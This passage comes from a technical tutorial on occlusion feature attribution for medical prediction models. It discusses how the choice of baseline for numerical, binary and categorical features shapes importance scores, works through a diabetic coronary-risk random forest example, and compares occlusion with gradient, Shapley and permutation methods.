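"Compared with the average" can also mean compared with the average prediction. If z has a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of z² over the population is 1. Subtracting this average from a patient's prediction gives z² − 1, whereas subtracting the prediction for the average input gives z².

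A patient at z = 0.8 scores −0.36 by the first calculation and +0.64 by the second, because the patient's predicted risk is lower than the average predicted risk but higher than that of a patient with an average measurement. The phrase "above average" alone could refer to either comparison.

The two references agree when the output is linear in the feature. Otherwise they differ by roughly half the curvature at the mean times the feature's variance. The gap can be small. In the earlier example of a patient aged 70, occluding age lowered the probability of complications by 0.29. If standardised age has a normal distribution, subtracting the average probability over all ages, with the enzyme level unchanged, gives 0.28.

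Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions of what a model predicts without a feature. One is the model's output at a single reference point, and the other is its average output over a distribution of references. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same distinction for Shapley values, calling the method Baseline Shapley when it uses one baseline and Random Baseline Shapley when it draws baselines at random. Ordinary occlusion with a mean baseline uses the average input, so an analyst who wants the average output has to run the model on many replacement values and average the results.

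### A coronary-risk model for patients with diabetes

*AI-based prediction for the risk of coronary heart disease* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a mean baseline to explain predictions to individual patients. The study included 1,273 people with type 2 diabetes in the endocrinology wards of a Beijing hospital, 304 of whom had coronary heart disease. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (500 here). They ranked 52 features by importance and kept the top eight.

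They computed occlusion scores on the predicted risk with b = 0, which they state represents the feature's mean. Their example is a 68-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.925. The averages and distances below come from combining their published figures for patients with and without the disease.

| Feature | Patient | Average of all patients | Distance in standard deviations | Average with heart disease | Score |
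|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | 3.32 | 4.57 | −1.0 | 4.13 | 0.425 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 65 | 81.9 | −1.3 | 76.9 | 0.300 |
| LDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 1.92 | 2.91 | −1.1 | 2.57 | 0.260 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 67 | 76.1 | −0.8 | 72.8 | 0.160 |
| Years with diabetes | 20 | 8.2 | +1.5 | 11.4 | 0.125 |
| Age | 68 | 56.7 | +0.8 | 64.9 | 0.105 |
| Platelets (billion/L) | 340 | 220.5 | +1.6 | 205.1 | 0.035 |
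| Years with hypertension | 3 | 6.6 | −0.4 | 10.3 | 0.025 |

The platelet count is the farthest from its average but has one of the lowest scores. A decision tree's output changes only when a variable crosses a threshold, so distance from the average matters less here than in a linear model.

Total cholesterol has the highest score, but the patient's cholesterol is low. The score of 0.425 means that raising total cholesterol from 3.32 to the average of about 4.57 would reduce the predicted risk from 0.925 to 0.5. The patient is also below average on heart rate, LDL cholesterol and diastolic pressure, and raising any one of these to its average would also reduce the predicted risk.

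This is the reverse of what most doctors would expect, since high cholesterol is a well-known cause of coronary heart disease. The patients labelled as having the disease already had it when the team collected the measurements, and their average cholesterol, heart rate and diastolic pressure were all lower than those of the other patients. Doctors commonly prescribe drugs that lower all three to people with heart disease, so the forest may have learned to associate low values with disease because they are a sign of treatment. Medication history was not among its inputs, so the published results can't confirm this.

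### Would changing the value change the risk?

Fan and colleagues suggest that the scores can guide diet and treatment, but the example shows why that is dangerous. A doctor who sees total cholesterol at the top of the list would probably try to lower it, even though the model attributes the high risk to a low value. Raising it would be no better supported. If treatment explains the pattern, stopping a cholesterol-lowering drug would raise the patient's cholesterol towards the average and lower the predicted risk, but make a heart attack more likely.

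An occlusion score measures how the model's output changes when someone edits a number in its input. It predicts the effect of a treatment only if the model has captured how the feature causes the disease and the treatment leaves the other inputs alone. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions in general are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. In this study, the team also did not follow patients over time. They describe the output as the risk of developing heart disease, but the forest learned to recognise people who already had it.

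### Why do the scores add up to more than the prediction?

The eight scores sum to 1.435, which is more than the predicted risk of 0.925 and more than the maximum probability of 1. This is possible because occlusion scores need not add up to the change in the output.

For example, suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.9 if cholesterol and heart rate are both low, and 0.2 otherwise. When both are low, replacing either value with an average one lowers the risk to 0.2, so each feature scores 0.7. The scores sum to 1.4, twice the drop from replacing both values, because each feature gets full credit for an effect that they produce together.

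In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues proved that occlusion always does this. They divide the difference between the output for the patient and the output at the baseline into two kinds of effect. An independent effect is the change that a feature produces by itself when all the others are at their baselines. An interaction effect, J(S), is the additional change that appears only when all the features in a group S have their actual values. Occlusion gives a feature its own independent effect plus the whole of every interaction it takes part in. An interaction between three features therefore enters the total three times, and

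sum of scores − [f(x) − f(b)] = sum over all groups S of (|S| − 1) × J(S)

where |S| is the number of features in the group. Other attribution methods divide an interaction between its members instead of repeating it.

For the coronary example, Fan and colleagues do not report the predicted risk of a patient who is average on all eight features, but it can't be below zero, so f(x) − f(b) is at most 0.925. The formula then gives an excess of at least 0.51, all of which comes from interactions. In this forest, a low cholesterol level seems to count for much more in combination with the patient's other values than it would alone.

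Interactions can also make the sum too small. The earlier model outputs the larger of two features, both equal to 1. The interaction effect of −1 cancels each feature's independent effect of 1, so both features score zero.

Such scores cannot be converted into shares of the risk. Cholesterol's score of 0.425 is 46% of the prediction and 30% of the sum of the scores, but neither percentage measures how much of the risk is due to cholesterol.

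### The average patient is not a healthy one

A mean baseline is useful in medicine because other baselines are hard to define. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) used a black image as the baseline for handwritten digits, but found that it made little sense to define a prostate-cancer patient whose features contain no information. They used the average patient in the training data instead. Any difference from the baseline is then a difference from the population average. Their method extends integrated gradients, but this interpretation also applies to occlusion.

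The patients in the coronary study are all ill enough to be in hospital. On average, they are 57 years old and have had diabetes for eight years, and almost one in four has coronary heart disease. Their average haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, is about 9.7%, while a healthy person's is below 5.7%.

Fan and colleagues explain negative scores by saying that some of a patient's features can be "normal" and so lower the risk. But with this baseline, a value gets a negative score whenever the model links it to a lower risk than a typical diabetic inpatient's value. Someone who has had diabetes for eight years would score about zero for its duration, even if the model gives a newly diagnosed patient a much lower risk. The team put the model on a public website where people with type 2 diabetes can check their own risk. Many users have never been in hospital for their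 diabetes and may well assume that the scores compare them with healthy people.

### When the mean is a poor choice

The mean of a roughly symmetrical variable is close to the values of many real patients. In a skewed variable, a few extreme values can pull the mean away from the typical patient, as in the enzyme example. Fasting insulin, one of the 52 features that Fan and colleagues started with, averaged 17.9 among patients without heart disease, but the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 58. Since insulin can't be negative, a small number of very high readings must account for much of that average.

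With such a variable, most patients fall on the same side of the baseline. If the logarithm of a measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is about 1.65 times the median and 69% of patients are below the mean. In a linear model with a positive weight, these patients get negative scores, although many of them are above the median.

Years with hypertension, one of the final eight features, poses a different problem because its mean may not describe a typical patient. The overall mean is 6.6 years, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 9. Suppose that 60% of patients have never had hypertension and the other 40% have had it for an average of 16.5 years. The mean would then be 6.6 years, which describes neither group well. The score for a patient without hypertension would reflect the difference between zero and 6.6 years, which is probably not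 the intended comparison. Zero years would be a more natural baseline, entered as about −0.7 on standardised data.

The median is often the better choice for a skewed measurement if the question is how a patient compares with others. Half the patients are on each side of it, and one extreme reading hardly moves it. If the analyst takes logarithms before training, the median still corresponds to the same original value (almost exactly, if the number of patients is even), but the mean does not. With a median baseline, however, signed scores in a linear model no longer average to zero over the data.

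A clinical normal value is more useful than either for identifying what is wrong with a patient, especially when the training data come from sick people. But many clinical norms are ranges, so the analyst has to choose a point within the range and report it. The model may also have seen few patients with healthy values. In the coronary data, a haemoglobin A1c of 5.7% is about 1.8 standard deviations below the average, so the prediction for such a patient would rest on much less evidence than one for an average patient.

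## What should replace a binary or categorical variable?

After standardisation, zero in a yes/no column stands for the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If the prevalence is 5%, zero corresponds to 0.05 in the original coding, a value no patient has. An analyst may therefore prefer a baseline of 0 (absent) or 1 (present) in that coding.

### Four baselines for a yes/no feature

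Suppose a condition has prevalence p, and a linear model adds w to its output for patients who have it. In the table, "carriers" are patients with the condition, and the last column uses p = 0.05 and w = 1.

| Baseline | Carrier's score | Non-carrier's score | Average absolute score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, b = 0 | w | 0 | pw | 0.05 |
| Present, b = 1 | 0 | −w | (1 − p)w | 0.95 |
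| The commoner value | As for absent if p < 0.5, otherwise as for present | As for absent if p < 0.5, otherwise as for present | The smaller of the two above | 0.05 |
| Mean, b = p | (1 − p)w | −pw | 2p(1 − p)w | 0.095 |

A carrier scores w more than a non-carrier whatever the baseline, but the average absolute score depends heavily on the baseline. If w = 1 and 50 of 1,000 patients are carriers, an absence baseline gives each carrier a score of 1 and everyone else 0, so the average absolute score is 0.05. A mean baseline gives each carrier 0.95 and everyone else −0.05, so the average almost doubles to 0.095.

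The choice of baseline for the binary feature can change its ranking. A normally distributed numerical feature with a weight of 0.1 per standard deviation has an average absolute score of 0.080 against its mean. It ranks above the binary feature if the binary baseline is absence, and below it if the binary baseline is the mean.

The reversal also depends on how the scores are summarised. With root-mean-square scores, the binary feature gets 0.22 under either baseline and the numerical feature gets 0.10. Squaring gives more weight to the large scores of the few carriers, so the binary feature ranks first with both baselines.

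### One zero with two meanings

Analysts often standardise the numerical columns and leave the yes/no columns as 0 and 1. The COVID-19 deterioration study, for example, standardised its vital signs but left hypertension as 0 or 1. An all-zero baseline then means "average" in some columns and "absent" in others, so a single ranking mixes the effect of setting a measurement to its average with the effect of marking a condition as absent.

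This is why the numerical feature would rank first in the example. To compare both features with their averages, the analyst can keep 0 for the numerical column and pass 0.05 for the binary one. If both columns are standardised, a value of about −0.23 represents absence in the binary column.

A related problem arises with regression coefficients, because the coefficient of a binary feature compares two groups, while that of a standardised numerical feature compares people one standard deviation apart. In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) recommends dividing numerical features by two standard deviations and centring binary ones without rescaling them, since the two values of an evenly split binary feature are already two standard deviations apart.

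In Gelman's example, a model of party allegiance in a 1992 US election survey, the coefficient for the parents' party rose from 0.49 to 1.66, while the coefficient for being Black stayed at −0.98. The parents' party coefficient went from being the smaller of the two in magnitude to being the larger.

Gelman centres every column, so a baseline of zero would be the average for every feature. But coefficients and occlusion scores treat rare features differently. Gelman's scaling gives the invented binary feature a coefficient of 1 and the numerical one 0.2, although their average occlusion scores against the mean are nearly equal. The coefficient describes the effect on someone who has the condition, whereas the average score also reflects how few people have it. Gelman notes that a full comparison of "yes" with "no" could overstate the importance of a rare feature.

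Gelman and Su's *standardize {arm}*, the help page for an R function, lists several codings for binary columns, including 0/1, −0.5/0.5 and centring. The next table shows the effect of a zero baseline on the same model, with p = 0.05 and w = 1, under these and two other codings.

| Coding of no / yes | What zero means | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | No | 0.05 |
| Centred or standardised | 5% yes | 0.095 |
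| −0.5 / 0.5, or −1 / 1 | Halfway between no and yes | 0.5 |
| 1 / 2 | One step below no | 1.05 |

With the halfway baseline, every patient scores either 0.5 or −0.5, so prevalence has no influence. A condition that affects one patient in a thousand would rank the same as an equally strong condition that affects half of patients.

### When absence can never score

If the baseline for a condition is its absence, patients without the condition always score zero for it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) calls this zero-baseline insensitivity. The paper is about Shapley values, but occlusion has the same property for any model.

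When a model has columns for 40 rare diseases, a doctor often wants the explanation of a patient's high risk to list only the diseases that the patient has. With a mean baseline, a patient with none of them would get 40 small negative scores. If each disease has a prevalence of 5% and an effect of 1, these scores add up to −2. That correctly describes how the patient differs from the average, but few doctors would want to read 40 entries to learn this.

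Replacing a binary variable with zero gives it no importance when it is already zero, which is a problem when the absence of something explains the prediction. Suppose vaccination lowers a raw risk score by 0.5 and 80% of patients are vaccinated. A zero baseline gives vaccination status no importance for an unvaccinated patient, even though that patient's score is 0.4 higher than it would be, on average, with a vaccination status drawn at random from the patient population.

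| Baseline | Vaccinated patient's score | Unvaccinated patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Vaccinated, 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mean, 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

With the first baseline, the explanation for an unvaccinated patient doesn't show that the missing vaccine raised the risk. If the analyst had named the column "unvaccinated" and swapped the 0s and 1s, a zero baseline would have produced the second row, even though the model's predictions would be the same for every patient. The mean and the more common value avoid this problem because they change with the coding.

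For a feature such as sex, neither value means that something is absent. A zero baseline makes the group coded as 0 the standard, so members of that group always get an importance score of zero for sex. Someone checking the model for discrimination might wrongly conclude that sex played no part in its predictions for that group.

### What does a model do with a fraction?

In a linear model, entering 0.05 for a condition adds exactly 5% of its effect, which is also the average effect over the population if 5% of people have the condition. A neural network also returns an output for 0.05, but if it was trained only on 0s and 1s, the data did not determine what that output should be.

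If x is 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers, the functions x and 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) give the same output for every real patient. A small network could learn either, and patient data would not distinguish them. If the prevalence is 0.4 and the baseline is the mean, carriers score 0.6 under the first function and 1 under the second. Non-carriers score −0.4 under the first and 0 under the second.

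Decision trees never blend the two values, because their output is constant between thresholds, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes. If a tree splits a yes/no column at 0.5, a mean of 0.4 goes to the "no" side and a mean of 0.6 to the "yes" side. The mean baseline therefore has the same effect as the more common value, and the column's importance score is zero for patients who already have that value.

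When the mean is the baseline, a small difference in prevalence can have a large effect on importance scores. Suppose two hospitals use the same tree, which splits a binary variable at 0.5, but each replaces the variable with its own mean. If the prevalence is 49% at the first hospital, carriers there get the full effect and the others get zero. If it is 51% at the second, carriers get zero and the others get the full effect with the opposite sign.

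An analyst who wants a comparison with the average can avoid fractions altogether by running the model with the feature at 0 and at 1, then weighting the two outputs by how common each value is. If Δ is the output at 1 minus the output at 0, with the patient's other features unchanged, the scores are

carrier: (1 − p)Δ  non-carrier: −pΔ

These are the mean-baseline formulas with w replaced by the feature's effect on that patient's prediction. They apply to any model, including trees and networks, and use only values that real patients have. They also take no more computation than ordinary occlusion, because one of the two outputs is the original prediction.

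### A zero that means "missing"

Some analysts reserve zero for missing values. Hirakawa, Yoshioka and colleagues (2022), in *Potential progression biomarkers of diabetic kidney disease*, followed 135 patients, 14 of whom lost kidney function rapidly. They coded yes/no features as 1 and −1, z-scored continuous measurements, and entered 0 for missing values in both. This keeps "no" separate from "missing", whereas both would be 0 in a 0/1 column with gaps filled with 0.

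They chose zero because it adds nothing to the weighted sums inside a neural network, and concluded that it does not change the model's inference. Ancona and colleagues argue similarly for zero baselines in general, but call the choice both reasonable and arbitrary.

A value of 0 adds nothing to a linear model's output, but this is a weaker reason to use it as the replacement than it seems, because the meaning of 0 depends on how the variable is coded. In a 0/1 column, 0 means "no", and in a −1/1 column it is the midpoint between "no" and "yes". With the second coding, a linear model treats a patient of unknown status as halfway between having the condition and not having it, even if only 5% of patients have it. A flexible network could learn a better response to 0, but only if enough training patients had missing values coded as 0.

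The study also shows why the absence of a property sometimes needs a score. The team added a flag for each substance measured in blood or urine: 1 if the level was too low to detect, −1 if the laboratory obtained a value and 0 if there was no measurement. Of the 50 features the team selected for closer analysis, 20 were flags. One was for NMP, a substance in urine, and a value of −1, meaning that NMP was detectable, lowered the predicted probability of rapid decline. With a 0/1 flag and absence as the baseline, occlusion would have given the flag a score of zero for patients with detectable NMP.

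Hirakawa and colleagues did not use occlusion. Their network generates a separate set of weights for each patient, and *Deep learning generates custom-made logistic regression models* explains how to score features in such a model. The method multiplies a feature's value by its weight, then subtracts the average of that product among patients with similar weights. In an ordinary linear model, where every patient has the same weights, this equals the occlusion score against the mean. A flag of −1 can therefore receive a score.

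### When zero is a diagnosis

When categories are coded as integers, zero is usually a real category. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that a zero baseline would make attributions meaningless for a feature with categories 0 to 3, for example. That is too strong for occlusion, since each score still compares a case's actual category with category 0, but the analyst probably never intended that comparison. Koenen and Wright also found in simulations that zero baselines worked less well with integer-coded categories.

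Tang, McGetrick and colleagues (2026) recognised and avoided this problem in *Exploratory deep-learning-driven early risk stratification of significant neurological injury*. They predicted brain injury in 43 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because the dataset was small, they used integer codes to limit the number of inputs. Occluding these inputs with zero would have changed every diagnosis to cardiac arrest and every age to the first month of life. Sex was coded as 1 or 2, so zero would not have corresponded to either sex.

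Instead, they used DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and compared each child with 64 real samples. The last column below estimates what occlusion with a zero baseline would have given, assuming the model simply adds the effect of the diagnosis to the effects of the other features.

| Diagnosis | Code | Average SHAP value | Estimated occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 0 | +0.409 | 0 |
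| Cardiogenic shock | 1 | +0.387 | −0.02 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 2 | −0.086 | −0.50 |
| Respiratory failure | 3 | −0.101 | −0.51 |
| Sepsis | 4 | −0.120 | −0.53 |

The diagnosis that raised the predicted risk most would have scored zero, and sepsis would have looked strongly protective. The SHAP values come from only 43 children, so they are weak evidence about brain injury, but they show how much the baseline matters.

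Using the mean of the codes would not help, because the codes follow alphabetical order. For example, the average of cardiac arrest (0) and sepsis (4) is pulmonary hypertension (2).

### Why encoded columns belong together

One-hot encoding avoids the false ordering by giving each category its own 0/1 column. Suppose a hospital records three types of admission: emergency, planned and transfer. The encoding for an emergency patient is (1, 0, 0). If the analyst treats each column as a separate feature and sets the first to zero, the model receives (0, 0, 0), which represents a patient with no type of admission.

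The training data cannot determine the right output for such a patient. Suppose one linear model has weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 for the three columns, and a second has weights of 1.6, 0.8 and 1.1 and a constant that is lower by 1. Every real patient has a 1 in exactly one column, so the two models make the same prediction for every real patient, but their occlusion scores for the emergency patient can differ.

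| Replacement for (1, 0, 0) | Score in first model | Score in second model |
|---|---|---|
| First column only: (0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| All columns, planned admission: (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All columns, average: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Replacing all three columns together removes the discrepancy because they still add up to 1.

Dummy coding drops one column, so a row of zeros stands for a reference category. Clearing the active column now produces a valid patient, but the software may have picked the reference category without regard to its meaning. Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a tutorial on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, standardises four numerical features and drops the first category of each of eight others. An all-zero baseline would describe a woman of average age with average working hours. White people make up 85% of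 the training data but do not have the code 0, so their scores for race would compare them with one of the four smaller groups only because of how the categories are numbered. The tutorial avoids this by using 100 real people as references.

Dummy coding also turns the eight categorical features into 45 columns, which would each appear separately in a ranking. Seldon shows how to get one score per feature by either adding up the Shapley values of its columns or replacing the columns as a group. Both gave the same ranking for a logistic regression. For occlusion, replacing the group is safer. If the columns are one-hot and the baseline is zero, the sum is just the active column's score, which was 0.6 in one of the admission models and 1.6 in the other.

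### Which category should stand in?

Sources disagree about whether the replacement should be a real category. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) feeds tables to neural networks as text and occludes characters with a symbol that never occurs in the data. The paper argues that a familiar character could add unwanted information and distort the scores.

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) argue in *BASED-XAI* that the replacement must be a valid category. They studied deletion tests, which remove features in order of attributed importance and measure how fast a model's performance falls. The performance curves were smoother when they replaced each categorical feature as a whole, for instance with its most common category, than when they altered one-hot columns separately. They did not test occlusion scores, but occlusion also runs the model on altered inputs, so impossible inputs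 can distort its results too.

For a model that is already trained, valid categories seem a better choice than an unfamiliar symbol. The symbol carries no information about the patient, but the model has learned to treat it as "unknown" only if the analyst hid some values during training. Otherwise, the model's response to it may be as arbitrary as its response to (0, 0, 0).

Rounding each column to a value found in the data doesn't always produce a valid category. A function in Interpret-Community's `interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans` module summarises a dataset by averages and can round each one to the nearest value in its column. For a single yes/no column, rounding the overall mean gives the more common value. But if three one-hot columns have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, all three round to 0, leaving no category selected. A tree that splits each column at 0.5 treats the unrounded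 shares the same way.

The most common category is a simple replacement, and a clinically meaningful one, such as planned admission, may be easier to explain. Either way, patients who already belong to the chosen category score zero. For a comparison with the whole population, the analyst can run the model with each category in turn and weight the outputs by the categories' shares, q_k:

s = f(x) − Σ q_k f(x with category k)

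In a linear model, this gives the emergency patient the same 0.34 as averaging the columns, but it never runs the model on a patient who is half emergency and half something else. The five diagnoses in the ECMO study would need four extra runs for each child. A feature with thousands of categories, such as a postcode, would need too many runs, but the analyst could draw a few dozen values at random from the training data and average the outputs.

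## When do occlusion rankings differ from those of gradient and other perturbation methods?

Even with the same baseline, different attribution methods can rank features differently. The methods are easiest to compare on a linear model, because each method's score for feature i reduces to a short formula.

| Method | Score | Effect of the patient's value | Effect of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
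| Gradient | w_i | None | None |
| Gradient × input | w_i x_i | Yes | None, because the reference is always zero |
| Occlusion, integrated gradients, Shapley value with one baseline | w_i (x_i − b_i) | Yes | Yes |

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

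The three methods in the last row agree because the slope is w_i everywhere. Integrated gradients averages a constant slope, and switching a feature from its baseline to its actual value adds the same amount whatever order the features are switched in. If the inputs are standardised and the baseline is zero, gradient × input gives the same scores too.

### Gradients need a unit instead of a baseline

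The invented risk model adds 0.02 × systolic blood pressure to 1 × creatinine. One patient has a blood pressure of 170 (mean 130) and a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL (mean 1.0). Some laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. Each cell gives the blood pressure score, then the creatinine score.

| Method | Creatinine in mg/dL | Creatinine in µmol/L | Both features standardised |
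|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02, 1 | 0.02, 0.011 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 3.4, 1.2 | 3.4, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Occlusion with the mean as baseline | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The gradient ranks creatinine first when creatinine is in mg/dL, but ranks blood pressure first when creatinine is in µmol/L, although the model makes the same predictions in both cases. A gradient is a change in output per unit of input, and one µmol/L is a much smaller step than one mg/dL. Standardising measures each feature in units of its standard deviation σ_i, which multiplies its gradient by σ_i. This is usually sensible, but the unit then depends on how much the feature varies in a particular group of patients.

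Changing a feature's unit doesn't change its gradient × input score, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the value grows. The score does change when standardising moves the feature's zero point. For a patient with a blood pressure of 140 and a creatinine level of 1.8 mg/dL, gradient × input ranks blood pressure first in raw units (2.8 against 1.8) and creatinine first after standardising (0.8 against 0.2).

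The gradients in the last column, 0.4 and 0.5, equal the two features' root-mean-square occlusion scores over all patients with a mean baseline. So in a standardised linear model, the gradient ranks features by their typical effect in the population, while occlusion ranks them by their effect in one patient. The two rankings differ here because this patient's blood pressure is unusual and the creatinine level is not. This fits Koenen and Wright's finding that plain gradients can detect which features matter while giving inaccurate effects for individual cases.

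Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor who puts $100,000 into a fund that multiplies money by 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 into one that multiplies it by 10. The gradient ranks the second fund first, which is correct for deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first fund contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

### When do the methods give identical scores?

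Ancona and colleagues also worked out when methods for neural networks give the same results. They compared occlusion with gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The last two work backwards through the network's layers. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, traces the difference between the output and the output at a reference input, while LRP traces the output itself.

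Their main result uses a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for any n features, the attributions add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero together. Occlusion has this property for n = 1 by definition, and integrated gradients has it when n is the total number of features. The five methods have it for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five give the same scores.

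Some pairs of methods give the same scores under weaker conditions. The version of LRP they studied equals gradient × input if the network's only nonlinear operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no additive constants and all its nonlinear operations turn 0 into 0. Many networks have such constants, so an analyst can't assume that LRP and DeepLIFT will match.

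No gradient method pairs with occlusion in this way, but integrated gradients is closely related. Both methods multiply a feature's distance from the baseline by an average slope, but occlusion moves only that feature, while integrated gradients moves all the features together from the baseline to the patient's values. The two averages can differ only if the slope for one feature depends on the values of others.

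To see how much this matters in practice, the team took 1,000 inputs from each of several image and text datasets. For each input, they set random groups of features to zero and correlated the change in output with the sum of the group's attributions. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation was highest for single features and fell steadily as the groups grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for measuring the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the network had learned something close to a weighted sum of words.

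Ancona and colleagues ranked the pixels in an image of a handwritten zero by occlusion and by integrated gradients, then deleted them in each order. The output changed faster at first with the occlusion order, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. The team suggests that some pixels have little effect when removed individually but a large effect when several are removed together.

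### Features that work together or replace each other

Two small models show both ways the rankings can differ. The first multiplies two standardised features. The second adds them and caps the sum at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use this second model to show a weakness of occlusion and gradients. The baseline is zero for both features.

| Method | z₁ × z₂ at (1, 2) | min(1, z₁ + z₂) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
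| Gradient | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the product, setting either feature to zero removes the whole output of 2, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the 2 between the features. In the capped sum, either feature alone reaches the maximum of 1, so removing one doesn't change the output. Occlusion therefore gives both a score of zero, as in the earlier model that outputs the larger of two features.

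These effects can reverse a ranking when there is a third feature. If we add 1.5 × z₃ to the product, with z₃ = 1, occlusion ranks z₃ last (1.5 against 2 for each of the others), while Shapley values rank it first (1.5 against 1). If we instead add 0.3 × z₃ to the capped sum, occlusion ranks z₃ first and Shapley values rank it last. Compared with Shapley values, occlusion gives higher scores to features that only have an effect together and lower scores to features that can replace each other.

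The reason is that a Shapley value averages over every order of adding the features, while occlusion uses only the orders in which the feature comes last. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition (one set of other features that are present). They add that the estimate is unbiased if the occluded features are independent of the rest. This must mean that the features' effects in the model are independent, rather than that the features are statistically independent, because the scores for the product differ however the two features are distributed.

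Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful attribution must allocate each joint effect exactly once, which occlusion fails to do. This objection is strong if the scores are meant to be shares of a prediction. It is weaker if a doctor wants to know how the predicted risk would change if one measurement were average, because the occlusion score, unlike a Shapley value, is exactly that change.

Methods also differ in how they divide a joint effect between features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because only that feature limits the output along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Occlusion gives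 each feature a score of 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero.

Redundancy is a particular problem for measurements taken at short intervals. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) describes intensive-care data with 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 points. The paper found that changing one point at a time was infeasible and gave maps that looked like random noise. It attributes the noise to the loss of continuity over time, but redundancy probably contributes too. If a patient's heart rate is about the same at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10, replacing the 10:05 reading removes very little information. Occluding a longer window removes more information, but the analyst then has to choose the window's length, and the paper notes that nobody knows how long the warning signs of circulatory failure last.

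### Flat stretches and thresholds

Occlusion and gradients both miss redundant features, but they differ when a single feature has reached its maximum effect. Suppose the output is min(1, x), the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 2. Replacing the value with the baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the occlusion score is 1. The gradient is zero because the output is flat around x = 2. A gradient can therefore rank the main cause of a prediction last when a patient's measurement is so extreme that the risk can hardly rise further.

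A threshold can instead make gradient × input score a feature much higher than occlusion does. Shrikumar and colleagues use an output that stays at 0 until x reaches 10 and then rises by 1 for each unit. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, and occlusion against a baseline of zero gives x a score of 0.1, but gradient × input gives it 10.1. At x = 9.9, both methods give zero, so a small change in x can move it from the bottom of a gradient × input ranking to the top.

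A decision tree's output is constant except at the splits, so the gradient is zero for almost every patient and gives no ranking. Occlusion can still rank the features, which is why Fan and colleagues could use it on their random forest.

### Replacing with the mean or shuffling

Covert and colleagues classify 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure and how they summarise the effect. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values between patients, whereas occlusion with a mean baseline replaces them with the mean. Permutation importance also usually measures the rise in the model's error rather than the change in its output, which is what an occlusion score measures.

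Measuring both occlusion and shuffling by the rise in mean squared error lets us compare the removal step alone. A correctly specified linear model has the right features and weights, so its only error is random noise e. If the analyst replaces a feature x that has weight β with a constant b, each patient's error becomes e + β(x − b). The noise contributes the same amount to the mean squared error as before, so the rise is β² times the average of (x − b)². That average is σ² + (μ − b)², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x. Shuffling replaces x with another patient's value x′ instead of b. The average of (x − x′)² is 2σ², because both values vary, so the rise is 2β²σ².

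| Replacement | Rise in mean squared error | Blood pressure | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | β²σ² | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Another constant, b | β²(σ² + (μ − b)²) | 6.92 if b = 0 | 1.25 if b = 0 |
| Shuffled values | 2β²σ² | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Shuffling always doubles the rise from mean replacement, so the two rankings are identical. This holds even if the features are correlated, since each formula contains only the feature's own weight and variance. Replacing a feature with a literal zero reverses the ranking, as it did for the root-mean-square scores. Those scores are the square roots of the values in the first two rows.

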